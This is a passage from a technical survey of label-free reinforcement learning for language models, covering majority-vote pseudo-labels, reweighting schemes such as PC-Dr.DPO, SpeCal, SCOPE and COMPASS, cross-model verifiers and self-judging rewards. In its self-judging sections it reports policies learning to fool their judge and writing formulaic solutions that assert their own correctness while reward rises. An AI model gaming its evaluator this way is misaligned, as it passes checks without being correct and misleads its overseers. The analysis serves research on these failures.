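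Long training on thousands of problems with a plain majority vote has failed even with careful tuning, and the stable results come from small sets of problems or short runs. This evidence doesn't show that collapse is inevitable. Stopping early would avoid the damage, but the reward can't be used to decide when to stop, because it rises while the policy improves and keeps rising towards 1 as the policy collapses.

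## Estimating the reliability of a vote without labels

Several methods use the vote shares, the policy's token probabilities or its internal activations to estimate how reliable each majority vote is, and then train less on the doubtful ones. They usually beat plain majority voting by a few percentage points. But all of these estimates come from the policy itself, so they may not distinguish a wrong answer that the policy strongly prefers from a right one.

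### Two ways a vote can fail

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* combines the two causes of voting errors, a wrong most probable answer and an unlucky sample, in one formula. Take a prompt with two possible answers and an odd number of rollouts. Let $B$ be 1 if the policy's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the most probable answer. The vote then produces a wrong pseudo-label with probability

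$$U = B + (1-2B)V$$

If $B=0$, this equals $V$, and the vote fails only through bad luck in sampling. If $B=1$, it equals $1-V$, and the vote succeeds only through good luck. More rollouts therefore help in the first case and hurt in the second:

| Share of rollouts correct | $B$ | Wrong vote, 9 rollouts | Wrong vote, 33 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 27% | 12% |
| 40% | 1 | 73% | 88% |

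If a fraction $\rho$ of rollouts is correct, then $V \le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$ for $m$ rollouts. This bound is loose (it gives 84% and 52% where the true values of $V$ are 27% and 12%), but it shows that sampling error decreases exponentially with $m$. The share of prompts with $B=1$ does not decrease, and it remains a fixed term in the paper's bound on the trained model's error however many rollouts or prompts the training uses.

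Vote counts alone don't determine $B$. Suppose a policy answers 12 in 60% of its rollouts and 15 in the other 40%. It produces the same votes whether the correct answer is 12 or 15, so no formula based only on those votes can identify the correct one. Across many prompts, answers with a high vote share are often correct, but measuring how often requires labels, and the relation varies. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with benchmark difficulty.

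With more than two answers, the case $B=1$ gets slightly worse, because a sample that misses the most probable answer may give another wrong answer. $U$ is then at least $1-V$. *Label-free steering* (2026) proves that, in the favourable case, the vote fails with probability at most $(K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$, where $K$ is the number of possible answers, $G$ the number of rollouts and $\Delta$ the correct answer's lead over the runner-up. With three answers, 64 rollouts and a lead of ten percentage points, the bound is 1.45, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The proof also assumes that the correct answer is in the lead, which a label-free method would need to establish.

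Experiments show both kinds of error. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct trained on 83 AMC problems, raising the number of rollouts from 16 to 64 made the pseudo-labels steadier and the learning curve smoother, although in the much longer runs of He and colleagues, more rollouts led to earlier collapse. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME 2025, nearly all of its pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. Sharpening still raised the model's average vote share to nearly 100%, and its accuracy fell to zero.

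Detecting wrong majorities would be very valuable. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang and colleagues used the answer key to remove every wrong pseudo-label and trained on the rest. Accuracy stayed stable, whereas it fell rapidly when they trained on all the pseudo-labels.

### Reweighting by vote share

The decomposition paper doesn't try to detect wrong majorities. Its method, Prompt-Conditional Distributionally Robust DPO (PC-Dr.DPO), aims only to limit the damage from sampling error. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

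1. Sample 32 rollouts, choose a pseudo-label, and form eight pairs. Each pair has a "winner" that matches the pseudo-label and a "loser" that doesn't.
2. Compute $\kappa$, the share of rollouts that give the most common answer, and set a temperature $\beta = 2\kappa$.
3. For each pair, compute $\nu$, a number between 0 and 1 that exceeds 0.5 if the policy has moved towards the winner since it generated the rollouts.
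4. Weight each pair in proportion to $\nu^{1/\beta}$, with the weights for a prompt summing to 1.

A weak majority gives a low temperature, which shifts weight towards pairs with a high $\nu$. Each pair's gradient is multiplied by $1-\nu$, so these pairs change the policy less, and the update for that prompt tends to shrink.

The adjustment is mild. Suppose a prompt has two pairs, with $\nu$ of 0.6 and 0.4. If 31 of the 32 rollouts agreed, the pairs' weights would be 0.55 and 0.45. With a vote share of 25%, they would be 0.69 and 0.31. The weighted average of $1-\nu$ would fall only from 0.49 to 0.46, or about 6%, whereas multiplying the update by the vote share would cut it by 75%. The adjustment has no effect at the first gradient step on a new batch, because the policy hasn't changed yet and every $\nu$ is exactly 0.5, so all pairs get equal weight. The method skips prompts with a unanimous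 vote, since they have no losing rollouts to pair.

Fixing the temperature at 2 for all prompts lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. The drop on AMC is surprisingly large for such a gentle reweighting. The paper reports one figure per setting and no spread across training runs, so some of the difference could be noise.

After the first update, PC-Dr.DPO chooses the pseudo-label with a different rule. For each answer, it adds up how much the previous update raised the log-probability of the rollouts that give it, and picks the answer with the highest total. This rule scored better than a plain vote in the same two tests (by 1.2 and 1.9 points), but it favours whatever the last update favoured, right or wrong. The chosen answer may also differ from the one whose vote share sets the temperature.

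The other part is a cache that stores the rollouts for a prompt when they all agree. If a later majority contradicts the stored answer, the method trains on the stored rollouts instead. This protects unanimous answers from being forgotten, even when they are wrong. Removing the cache lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%.

The main evaluation covers five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and six benchmarks, four in mathematics plus GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. The baselines are TTRL, Co-rewarding and RENT, which rewards low token entropy. The paper reports that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best baseline in 24 of 30 settings. These include 18 wins, four ties and two settings, both on AIME 2025, in which every method collapsed.

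### Weights from hidden states

Vote shares use only the final answer of each response. *SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the policy's hidden states, the vectors of internal activations it computes for each token. It leaves the reward unchanged and uses these vectors to rescale the advantages, both for whole prompts and for single rollouts.

SpeCal averages the hidden states of each rollout over its tokens, at eight layers spread through the network, and joins the results into one vector of length 1. The eight rollouts for a prompt give eight vectors. Subtracting their mean leaves at most seven independent directions of variation, with sizes $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_7$ (the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the centred vectors). SpeCal computes two quantities from them:

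$$m = \tfrac{1}{8}\sum_k \lambda_k, \qquad \mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \quad p_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_l \lambda_l}$$

The first, the spectral mass, measures how far the rollouts spread out. The second, the effective rank, measures how many directions they spread in. It is 1 if they all vary along a single line and 7 if they vary equally in every direction. The weight for the prompt is

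$$w = m \cdot \exp\Big(-\frac{(\mathrm{ER}/7 - 0.45)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\Big)$$

The exponential factor is highest for a moderate number of directions. It is about 0.47 for one direction, 1.00 for three equal ones and 0.09 for seven. Tang and colleagues reason that rollouts varying along one line offer too little contrast to learn from, while rollouts scattered in every direction share no structure.

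Each rollout also gets its own weight. SpeCal finds the main directions of variation among the other seven rollouts and computes what fraction of this rollout's deviation from their mean lies in those directions. Leaving the rollout out prevents an odd response from raising its own score. SpeCal divides this fraction by the group average and limits the result to between 0.25 and 2. It applies both weights to the advantages after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, because that division would otherwise cancel the prompt-level weight. SpeCal also rescales the weights across the batch so that they shift emphasis between prompts instead of shrinking every update.

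Tang and colleagues trained two models for 500 steps on the harder problems of DeepMath-103K. They compared SpeCal with six label-free baselines: TTRL, token entropy, sequence entropy, self-certainty, Co-rewarding and SCRL, which accepts only decisive majorities and penalises likely wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three training runs:

| Model and test | Best label-free baseline | SpeCal | Answer key |
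|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, six mathematics benchmarks | 42.7 (TTRL) | 45.6 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, three general benchmarks | 66.0 (TTRL) | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mathematics | 47.9 (TTRL) | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, general | 50.0 (SCRL) | 50.9 | 45.1 |

The mathematics gains look solid. Removing any one of the three components (spectral mass, effective rank or rollout weights) lowered Qwen's average to between 44.2% and 44.5%, still above TTRL. The default settings scored best in tests on these same benchmarks, which inflates the headline figure, but even the worst settings tried beat TTRL by 1.4 points. Training was only slightly slower, at 198 seconds per step on Qwen against 192 for TTRL.

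The gains on general benchmarks are less certain. The majority-vote baseline for Qwen is 67.0% instead of 66.0% in a second comparison in the paper, which would reduce the gain to 0.3 points. Taking hidden states from 16 layers instead of eight lowered the general average to 65.9%, while using four layers raised it to 69.2%.

### Votes weighted by confidence

Another approach weights each response's vote by the model's confidence in it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) introduces one such method, SCOPE. At each token, SCOPE takes the $k$ most probable candidates and computes the negative average of their log-probabilities, which is high when one candidate dominates. With two candidates, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. SCOPE averages these values within each reasoning step (a block of text between blank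 lines), then averages over steps, so a short, uncertain step counts as much as a long, confident one. The answer with the largest total confidence across responses wins the vote.

SCOPE also divides the 64 rollouts into subgroups and gives each its own pseudo-label, chosen by a confidence-weighted vote among responses drawn at random, with replacement, from all 64. An answer that wins 70% of these votes becomes the label for about 70% of the subgroups. SCOPE therefore rewards more than one answer when the vote is close and only one when it is decisive. This in effect estimates the vote's reliability, but it measures how much the vote would change with another sample, which is $V$ and not $B$. During training, SCOPE picks the subgroup size that best balances agreement with the labels against the number of distinct labels.

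COMPASS, the method in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Tang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), calculates a response's confidence from the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position. The confidence is $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of this gap over the response. It depends only on the gap's variation, not its size, so a response with a gap of 0.1 at every position gets the maximum confidence of 1, the same as one with a gap of 0.9 throughout.

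Since the gap lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and confidence can't fall below 0.61. A confidence-weighted vote can therefore overturn a plain vote only if the counts are fairly close. In the paper's worked example, three responses to a competition problem give the correct answer, 204, and three give 36. The confidences add up to 2.455 for 204 and 2.414 for 36, so 204 wins by less than 2%.

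COMPASS then multiplies the reward for matching the pseudo-label by a credibility score, which is the highest confidence among responses that agree with the pseudo-label divided by the highest confidence among all responses. In the example, the pseudo-label, 204, is correct, and the most confident response that gives it has a confidence of 0.824. The most confident response overall has 0.840 but gives a wrong answer, 54. The credibility score is therefore 0.98, which wrongly reduces the reward for the correct answer, though only slightly.

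On its own, this factor would cancel in GRPO, because it is the same for every rewarded response to the prompt. It has an effect only because COMPASS adds a second reward, which averages the gaps over the response with extra weight on uncertain tokens. This path reward measures certainty and doesn't depend on the final answer, so it favours decisive reasoning whether or not the reasoning is right. Two correct responses in the paper have path rewards of 0.849 and 0.093, so the path reward can matter almost as much as agreement with the vote.

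Both papers compare their method with TTRL on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. SCOPE's average also includes AIME 2025, and COMPASS's includes GPQA-Diamond:

| Method | Model | TTRL, average % | Method, average % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.0 | 41.4 |
| SCOPE | Qwen3-1.7B | 41.9 | 44.0 |
| SCOPE | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 28.2 |
| SCOPE | Qwen3-8B | 58.2 | 62.2 |
| COMPASS | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 19.4 | 19.5 |
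| COMPASS | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| COMPASS | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.5 | 46.3 |

SCOPE also averaged higher than the other baselines in its paper, which vary by model and include Intuitor, Co-rewarding and EVOL-RL (a majority vote plus a novelty reward). It lost to TTRL once, by 1.3 points on MATH-500 with the Llama model. COMPASS also lost to TTRL once, scoring 3.5% against 6.7% on AIME 2024 with the Llama model. Its developers suspect that uncertain tokens in such a weak model reflect confusion, and that rewarding decisiveness there therefore reinforces guesses. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they trained both COMPASS and TTRL for about a fifth of TTRL's usual length, so that comparison is weak evidence about long runs.

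*Timbre* (2026), which addresses multimodal models, combines several views of the same input and adjusts each view's weight according to shifts in the policy's confidence.

### Steadier training or better weights?

Training on majority votes often lowers accuracy over time, and a method can finish ahead just by slowing that decline, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that the method gives more weight to correct answers. Some of PC-Dr.DPO's largest gains are of this kind. On the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, TTRL reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%. The paper compares final checkpoints rather than the best one from each run, so this result is good evidence of steadier training.

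SpeCal's results with other rewards suggest the same. When Tang and colleagues used token entropy as the reward, adding SpeCal's weights raised Qwen's average on general benchmarks from 36.7% to 56.0%. With self-certainty, the average rose from 47.5% to 58.6%. The gains were largest for the rewards that did worst on their own.

One could test whether the weights track correctness by computing them on a fixed set of rollouts and comparing them with the answer key, for example by AUROC. SpeCal's paper reports no such test, even though its training problems have known answers. It proves that hidden states and answers together carry at least as much information about reliability as answers alone, but this is true of any additional data and doesn't show that SpeCal's formula extracts the useful part. The paper also proves that the weights converge to fixed values as the number of rollouts grows.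 Those values describe the policy, and the appendix states that they are not the same as correctness.

PC-Dr.DPO's AIME 2025 run is direct evidence against treating vote share as a measure of correctness. It also shows that as the policy sharpens, vote shares approach 100% on every prompt, so all the temperatures approach 2 and the method stops distinguishing between prompts. Lin and colleagues make a related criticism, arguing that many fixes for majority voting treat pseudo-label errors as fixed when the errors get worse during training.

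COMPASS has somewhat better support. It found that the gap between the two most likely tokens was larger and steadier in correct responses than in incorrect ones. But a vote has to choose between responses to the same prompt. If the comparison mixes easy and hard prompts, part of the difference may only reflect that easy problems produce both steadier text and more correct answers.

The SCOPE paper reports that, during training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 25.4% of pseudo-labels were correct with TTRL, 29.6% with SCOPE when all 64 rollouts were in one group, and 30.7% with the full method. COMPASS's pseudo-labels were also more accurate than TTRL's in a run on AIME 2024. These results are encouraging but partly circular, because each method votes over rollouts from the policy it trained, and a better policy produces better votes under any rule. Applying both voting rules to the same rollouts would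 isolate the effect of the vote weights.

Better pseudo-labels also didn't guarantee a better policy. On AIME 2024, SCOPE scored 16.7% with a single group, almost the same as TTRL's 16.5%, and 22.5% with subgroups. For this model, most of the gain seems to have come from rewarding several candidate answers, not from picking the right one more often. On Qwen3-8B, each component alone again added less than a point on this benchmark, and the two together added 5.6 points.

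### Scoring by a different model

A second model can reveal errors that don't show up in the policy's own votes. Gorbett and Shirazi compute the reward from the log-probabilities that a frozen second model, the verifier, assigns to the policy's responses. This takes one pass through the verifier and no text generation. In the main experiments, each token gets its own reward, normalised at each position across the eight responses to a prompt. If the two models tokenise text differently, the method divides each verifier token's log-probability among the policy's tokens according to how many characters they share with it.

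For a reward equal to the total log-probability of a response $y$ under the verifier $\pi_\phi$, the expected reward of the policy $\pi_\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\phi(y)] = -H(\pi_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi)$$

Here $H$ is the policy's entropy. Maximising this reward pulls the policy towards the verifier's distribution and makes the policy less varied. Without any other constraint, the best policy would always give the verifier's single most probable response. This is still a form of sharpening, except that the verifier's probabilities determine which responses become more likely.

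Gorbett and Shirazi tested the method on open-ended instructions, where responses have no short final answer to vote on. They trained small models from four families on UltraFeedback prompts. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared responses on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of comparisons with their starting models, counting ties as half. The method also did better than RENT on three starting models. For the pretrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, its win rate was 71.4%, compared with 58.0% for RENT.

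A control with a randomly initialised verifier still won 55.8% of comparisons with the base model, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on the verifier's training. Every trained verifier gave a win rate of at least 59.2%. When Qwen2.5-0.5B acted as its own verifier, the win rate was 63.0%, compared with 70.0% for the best verifier from another family. But that verifier was also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using a different family.

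None of these results measures correctness directly. The paper acknowledges that the reward reflects how unsurprising a response is, and some of its samples show that an unsurprising response can be wrong. When asked for the capital of Australia, the trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct correctly named Canberra but falsely added that it is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) offers more direct evidence that another model's probabilities track correctness, though it scores responses without training on them. On MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K, scores from a second model separated correct from incorrect responses better than the first model's own uncertainty did. The second model didn't have to be stronger than the first for this to work on MMLU, although a stronger one helped on TriviaQA.

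A second model will catch fewer of a policy's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. In a second dataset of 349 models, models with the same architecture also agreed more often. A verifier from another family may therefore help, but a more capable verifier may make errors closer to those of a capable policy.

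In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates. The errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two estimates from the same model and 0.59 between estimates from different models. Averaging 30 estimates is therefore only as informative as averaging about 1.1 independent estimates if they come from one model, or about 1.65 if they come from different models. Unlike in the study by Kim and colleagues, models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

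A second model can be a useful verifier even if it and the policy often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose the policy is wrong on 40 of 100 questions, and the verifier is also wrong on 20 of those. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the 20, the verifier repeats 12 of the policy's 40 errors and gives a different answer on the other 28. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to this rate of repeated errors. Among all pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong, it measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

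These correlations describe fixed models, but a policy changes during training. A reward that pulls the policy towards the verifier will tend to make their errors more alike, so as training goes on, their agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Gorbett and Shirazi trained for only one pass over 5,000 prompts and say they did not test long runs.

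## Using the model as a judge to correct its own reward

A policy can also read a finished response and judge whether it is correct. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so even if the judge has the same parameters as the policy, it can reject an answer that the policy keeps giving, which majority voting can't do. Self-judging usually raises accuracy in short training runs, but in longer runs the policy can learn to write whatever the judge accepts. The remedies that have worked best use some labels.

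### From self-rewarding to reinforcement learning

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early version of the idea, the model scored its own responses, paired better ones with worse ones, trained on the pairs with DPO, and repeated the cycle. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SERL* that this method needed supervised fine-tuning first and had no training objective for judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added such an objective. Ou and colleagues reran both methods on Qwen3-8B without the initial fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model's win rate (adjusted for response length) fell from 52.4% to 51.3% with self-rewarding and rose to 54.7% with meta-rewarding.

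Later work used the judge's verdict directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) did this with a method known as RLSR. A fixed copy of Qwen2.5-7B received the question and the policy's final answer, and judged the answer correct or incorrect. The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. The paper tested four judge prompts, and the policy learned to fool the judge under three of them. With the fourth, most explicit prompt, training raised performance by about 20%, as much as training with a program that checks the arithmetic.

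On simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of incorrect answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones, but the policy still improved. On the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition, Qwen2.5-7B reached 43% before it stopped improving. Simonds and colleagues report this as an 8% gain, which is less than two of the exam's 20 problems. They suspect the fixed judge caused the plateau.

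In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (RLME), Rentschler and Roberts (2026) show a judge the problem and the solution, ask "Is the answer correct?", and use the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. When Qwen3-4B-Base judged itself with its current parameters, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from about 30% to over 90%, though part of the rise may come from learning to put the answer in the required format. Its learning curve stayed close to that of a model trained with the answer key. They mention DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) as similar concurrent work.

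When Rentschler and Roberts trained for longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and included statements that they were correct, or repeated the final answer many times. Averaging the judgements of four different models did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answer for 10% of the training prompts kept accuracy stable, and 1% worked almost as well.

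The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few labels were enough. Once the policy can fool the judge, "Yes" has a probability near 1 on most prompts, and the rewards differ by only a few hundredths. When the judge is given the true answer, a wrong solution might get a "Yes" probability of 0.01, which is a reward of −4.6. Like Dr. GRPO, RLME doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so if the group also contains a correct solution, the advantages are far larger than on prompts where the judge isn't given the answer.

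*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) splits the judgement into smaller checks. In its method, RLCE, a frozen copy of the starting policy writes tests for each pair of distinct answers in a group. If "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, one test might be whether the speaker's tone fits the words. The frozen copy then checks each test against the input. An answer's score is the share of its supporting tests that pass minus the share of its opposing tests that pass, and every rollout with the top-scoring answer gets a reward of 1. The score doesn't depend on how many rollouts gave the answer, so an answer from one rollout can outscore an answer from seven.

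Ong and colleagues compared this with direct self-judging, starting from Qwen3.5-9B. The scores are accuracy or F1 in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Benchmark | No training | Direct self-judging | Evidence tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentQA (intentions) | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| MOSEI (sentiment) | 64.9 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 63.1 | 60.4 | 69.5 |
| PrefEval (user preferences) | 44.7 | 46.7 | 75.4 |

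Direct self-judging helped a little on three benchmarks and hurt performance on the fourth. The same starting model was a much better judge when it had specific claims to check.

### A bounded correction to the vote

RLCE ignores the vote count, but *When Models Judge Themselves* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps it and lets a judge adjust it within fixed limits. The models are multimodal, and each training problem consists of an image and a question, mostly from geometry. The main policy is Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct.

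A frozen copy of the starting policy reads each rollout and gives it a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The judge's instructions put half the weight on the answer, 30% on the reasoning and 20% on the use of the image. If $n(a)$ of $G$ rollouts give answer $a$, a rollout with that answer gets the reward

$$R = \frac{n(a)}{G}\,g(s)$$

minus 0.5 if it breaks the format rules. The factor $g$ is

$$g(s) = 1 + \lambda_+\,u(s) - \lambda_-\,d(s), \qquad u(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(t_h-s)/\tau_h}}, \quad d(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(s-t_l)/\tau_l}}$$

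Both $u$ and $d$ are sigmoid functions, which change smoothly between 0 and 1. The term $u$ raises the reward and grows as the score increases, reaching 0.5 at the upper threshold $t_h$. The term $d$ lowers the reward and grows as the score decreases, reaching 0.5 at the lower threshold $t_l$. $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ set the largest possible increase and decrease in the reward, and $\tau_h$ and $\tau_l$ set how gradually $u$ and $d$ change.

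Wu and colleagues call $g$ a calibration function, but they set its parameters by hand and don't fit it to labels, so $g(s)$ does not estimate the probability that a response is correct. It is meant to limit the damage from a bad judgement. They report that training on the raw judge score was unstable because a few high-scoring rollouts dominated the updates.

Suppose five of eight rollouts share a wrong answer, to which the judge gives 0.2, and three share the right answer, to which it gives 0.9. To see the mechanism clearly, take limits of 0.5, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4, and a smoothness of 0.1, which are not the paper's values. Then $g(0.2) \approx 0.56$ and $g(0.9) \approx 1.44$:

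| | Wrong answer (5 rollouts) | Right answer (3 rollouts) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Illustrative settings | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Wu and colleagues' settings | 0.60 | 0.38 |

With the illustrative settings, the judge reverses the order of the right and wrong answers. Under ordinary GRPO, the right answer's advantage rises from −1.29 to +1.29, and the wrong answer's falls from +0.77 to −0.77.

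With the same limits, the judge can't reverse a seven-to-one vote for the wrong answer. The same judge scores give the wrong answer a reward of 0.49 and the right one 0.18. Because $g$ always lies between $1-\lambda_-$ and $1+\lambda_+$, the judge can't overturn a lead whose ratio is $(1+\lambda_+)/(1-\lambda_-)$ or more. With limits of 0.5 this ratio is 3, so the judge can overturn a vote of five to three but not six to two. Once the wrong answer's lead reaches this ratio, a bounded judge can only slow the policy's shift toward that answer.

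### How much the judge changes at the published settings

Wu and colleagues set both limits to 0.2, the thresholds to 0.95 and 0.40, and both smoothness values to 1. A smoothness of 1 is as wide as the whole range of scores, so both sigmoids stay in their middle region and $g$ goes only from about 0.94 at a score of 0 to 1.03 at a score of 1, a ratio of 1.10. The narrowest lead among eight rollouts is four to three, a ratio of 1.33. Apart from the format penalty, the judge can therefore break ties between answers but can't overturn any lead. In the example, the wrong answer stays well ahead. Under ordinary GRPO the advantages would be the same as without a judge, because the group still has two reward values in the same order.

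Sharper thresholds would make little difference. With limits of 0.2, the ratio can't exceed 1.5, so the judge could at best overturn a four-to-three vote.

The judge can still rank rollouts that share an answer. Suppose all eight rollouts agree, and the judge scores four of them 0.9 and the other four 0.6. Answer frequency alone gives every rollout a reward of 1, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. With the judge, the rewards are about 1.02 and 0.99, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns this gap into advantages of +1 and −1. When all rollouts agree, a factor meant to make a small correction would determine the prompt's whole update.

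Wu and colleagues' full method avoids that division. It multiplies the rewards by a constant $\alpha$, which they set to 1, and replaces the group mean with a log-sum-exp baseline:

$$A_k = \alpha R_k - \log\sum_{j=1}^{G} e^{\alpha R_j} = \log q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{e^{\alpha R_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha R_j}}$$

Each $q_k$ is a share of a total, so it is below 1 and its logarithm is negative. Every rollout therefore has a negative advantage, even the best one in its group. With the illustrative rewards of 0.35 and 0.54, the advantages are −2.15 for the wrong answer and −1.97 for the right one. The update pushes down the probability of all eight rollouts, and it pushes the right answer down only slightly less than the wrong one.

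The paper doesn't discuss this sign. It is less harmful than it looks, because a constant subtracted from every advantage cancels out of the expected update when the samples come from the current policy. In a finite sample, though, the constant adds noise, and here it is about 2.1 (the logarithm of eight), while the difference between right and wrong is only 0.19. Lowering the probability of whatever the policy has just sampled also tends to keep it from settling on one answer, which may partly explain why its entropy stayed higher than with majority voting.

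Wu and colleagues explain the update differently, as gradually matching the policy to the distribution $q$, which preserves several good candidates. But matching the policy to $q$ would weight each rollout by the positive value $q_k$, whereas their update weights it by $\log q_k$. In their appendix derivation, they move from $q_k$ to $\log q_k$ by analogy.

### What the judge added

The ablation trains the same model with each part of the reward. The figures are accuracy in percent on two visual mathematics benchmarks, and they match the main results for training on Geometry3K, a set of 2,101 training problems:

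| Reward | MathVision | DynaMath | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0 | 20.3 | 22.65 |
| Majority vote | 27.5 | 21.4 | 24.45 |
| Answer frequency | 25.2 | 20.5 | 22.85 |
| Judge score | 27.3 | 21.1 | 24.20 |
| Majority vote and judge | 28.4 | 22.7 | 25.55 |
| Answer frequency and judge | 30.1 | 23.7 | 26.90 |
| Full method, with log-sum-exp baseline | 30.9 | 24.2 | 27.55 |

Answer frequency alone gave almost no improvement, and the judge alone did about as well as the vote. Combining the two gained more than the sum of their separate gains. The judge can't overturn an answer's lead in frequency at these settings, so most of this improvement must come from something else, most likely from ranking rollouts that agree on the answer, at least in the version with ordinary GRPO. The last step, from 26.90 to 27.55, is too small to support much of a conclusion. On MathVision it amounts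 to two or three of the 304 problems, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across training runs.

Training on Geometry3K with the full method raised the average score across five benchmarks from 34.6% to 37.9%, compared with 35.4% for majority voting and 37.7% for GRPO with the answer key. On two other training sets, the full method beat majority voting by about a point and scored slightly below GRPO with the answer key. It also improved seven other models, including Qwen2-VL-2B, whose MathVision score rose from 12.8% to 16.3% with the full method but fell to 9.6% with majority voting. Judging every rollout made training take 1.4 times as long.

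Wu and colleagues also measured how often the judge and the vote were right. They sampled eight rollouts per problem on a batch from Geometry3K and picked an answer either by frequency or by average judge score:

| Policy | Vote correct | Judge correct | Vote and judge agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| After training | 48.6% | 50.3% | 73.8% |

The judge was initially 3.9 points more accurate than the vote, so it had information to add. Wu and colleagues interpret the growing agreement between the two signals as a sign that they reinforce each other, but it also leaves the judge less to correct. The judge's lead shrank to 1.7 points, and because the judge never changed, the policy must have moved towards answers that the judge rates highly.

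A judge that shares the policy's mistake cannot correct the reward. In one of the paper's examples, the corners of a quadrilateral divide each side of a 9-foot square in the ratio 1:2, and the question asks for the quadrilateral's area. The answer is $3^2 + 6^2 = 45$ square feet. The policy subtracted 3 from 9 and squared the result to get 36. The frozen judge gave this answer a fairly high score, and the policy gave the same wrong answer after training.

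The policy also lost some variety. The share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts, averaged over the two benchmarks, fell from 57% to 54%. It fell to 48% with majority voting and to 53% with the answer key.

### Judges that learn during training

A frozen judge can't improve with the policy. Wu and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and Simonds and colleagues blame it for the plateau they saw. Letting the judge share the policy's current parameters doesn't seem to help much. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference on GSM8K between a judge that changed with the policy and a frozen copy. The alternative is to train the model to judge, which requires a reward for good judgements.

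SERL, a method by Ou and colleagues, rewards a model's judgements for being consistent with each other. The model writes four responses to an open-ended prompt and compares them in pairs. It judges each pair four times, twice in each order, because the order often affects which response a language model prefers. A response's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. A judgement's reward is +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking of the responses and −1 if it contradicts that ranking. To keep responses from growing longer, SERL counts only comparisons between responses of similar length and gives more credit to shorter winners.

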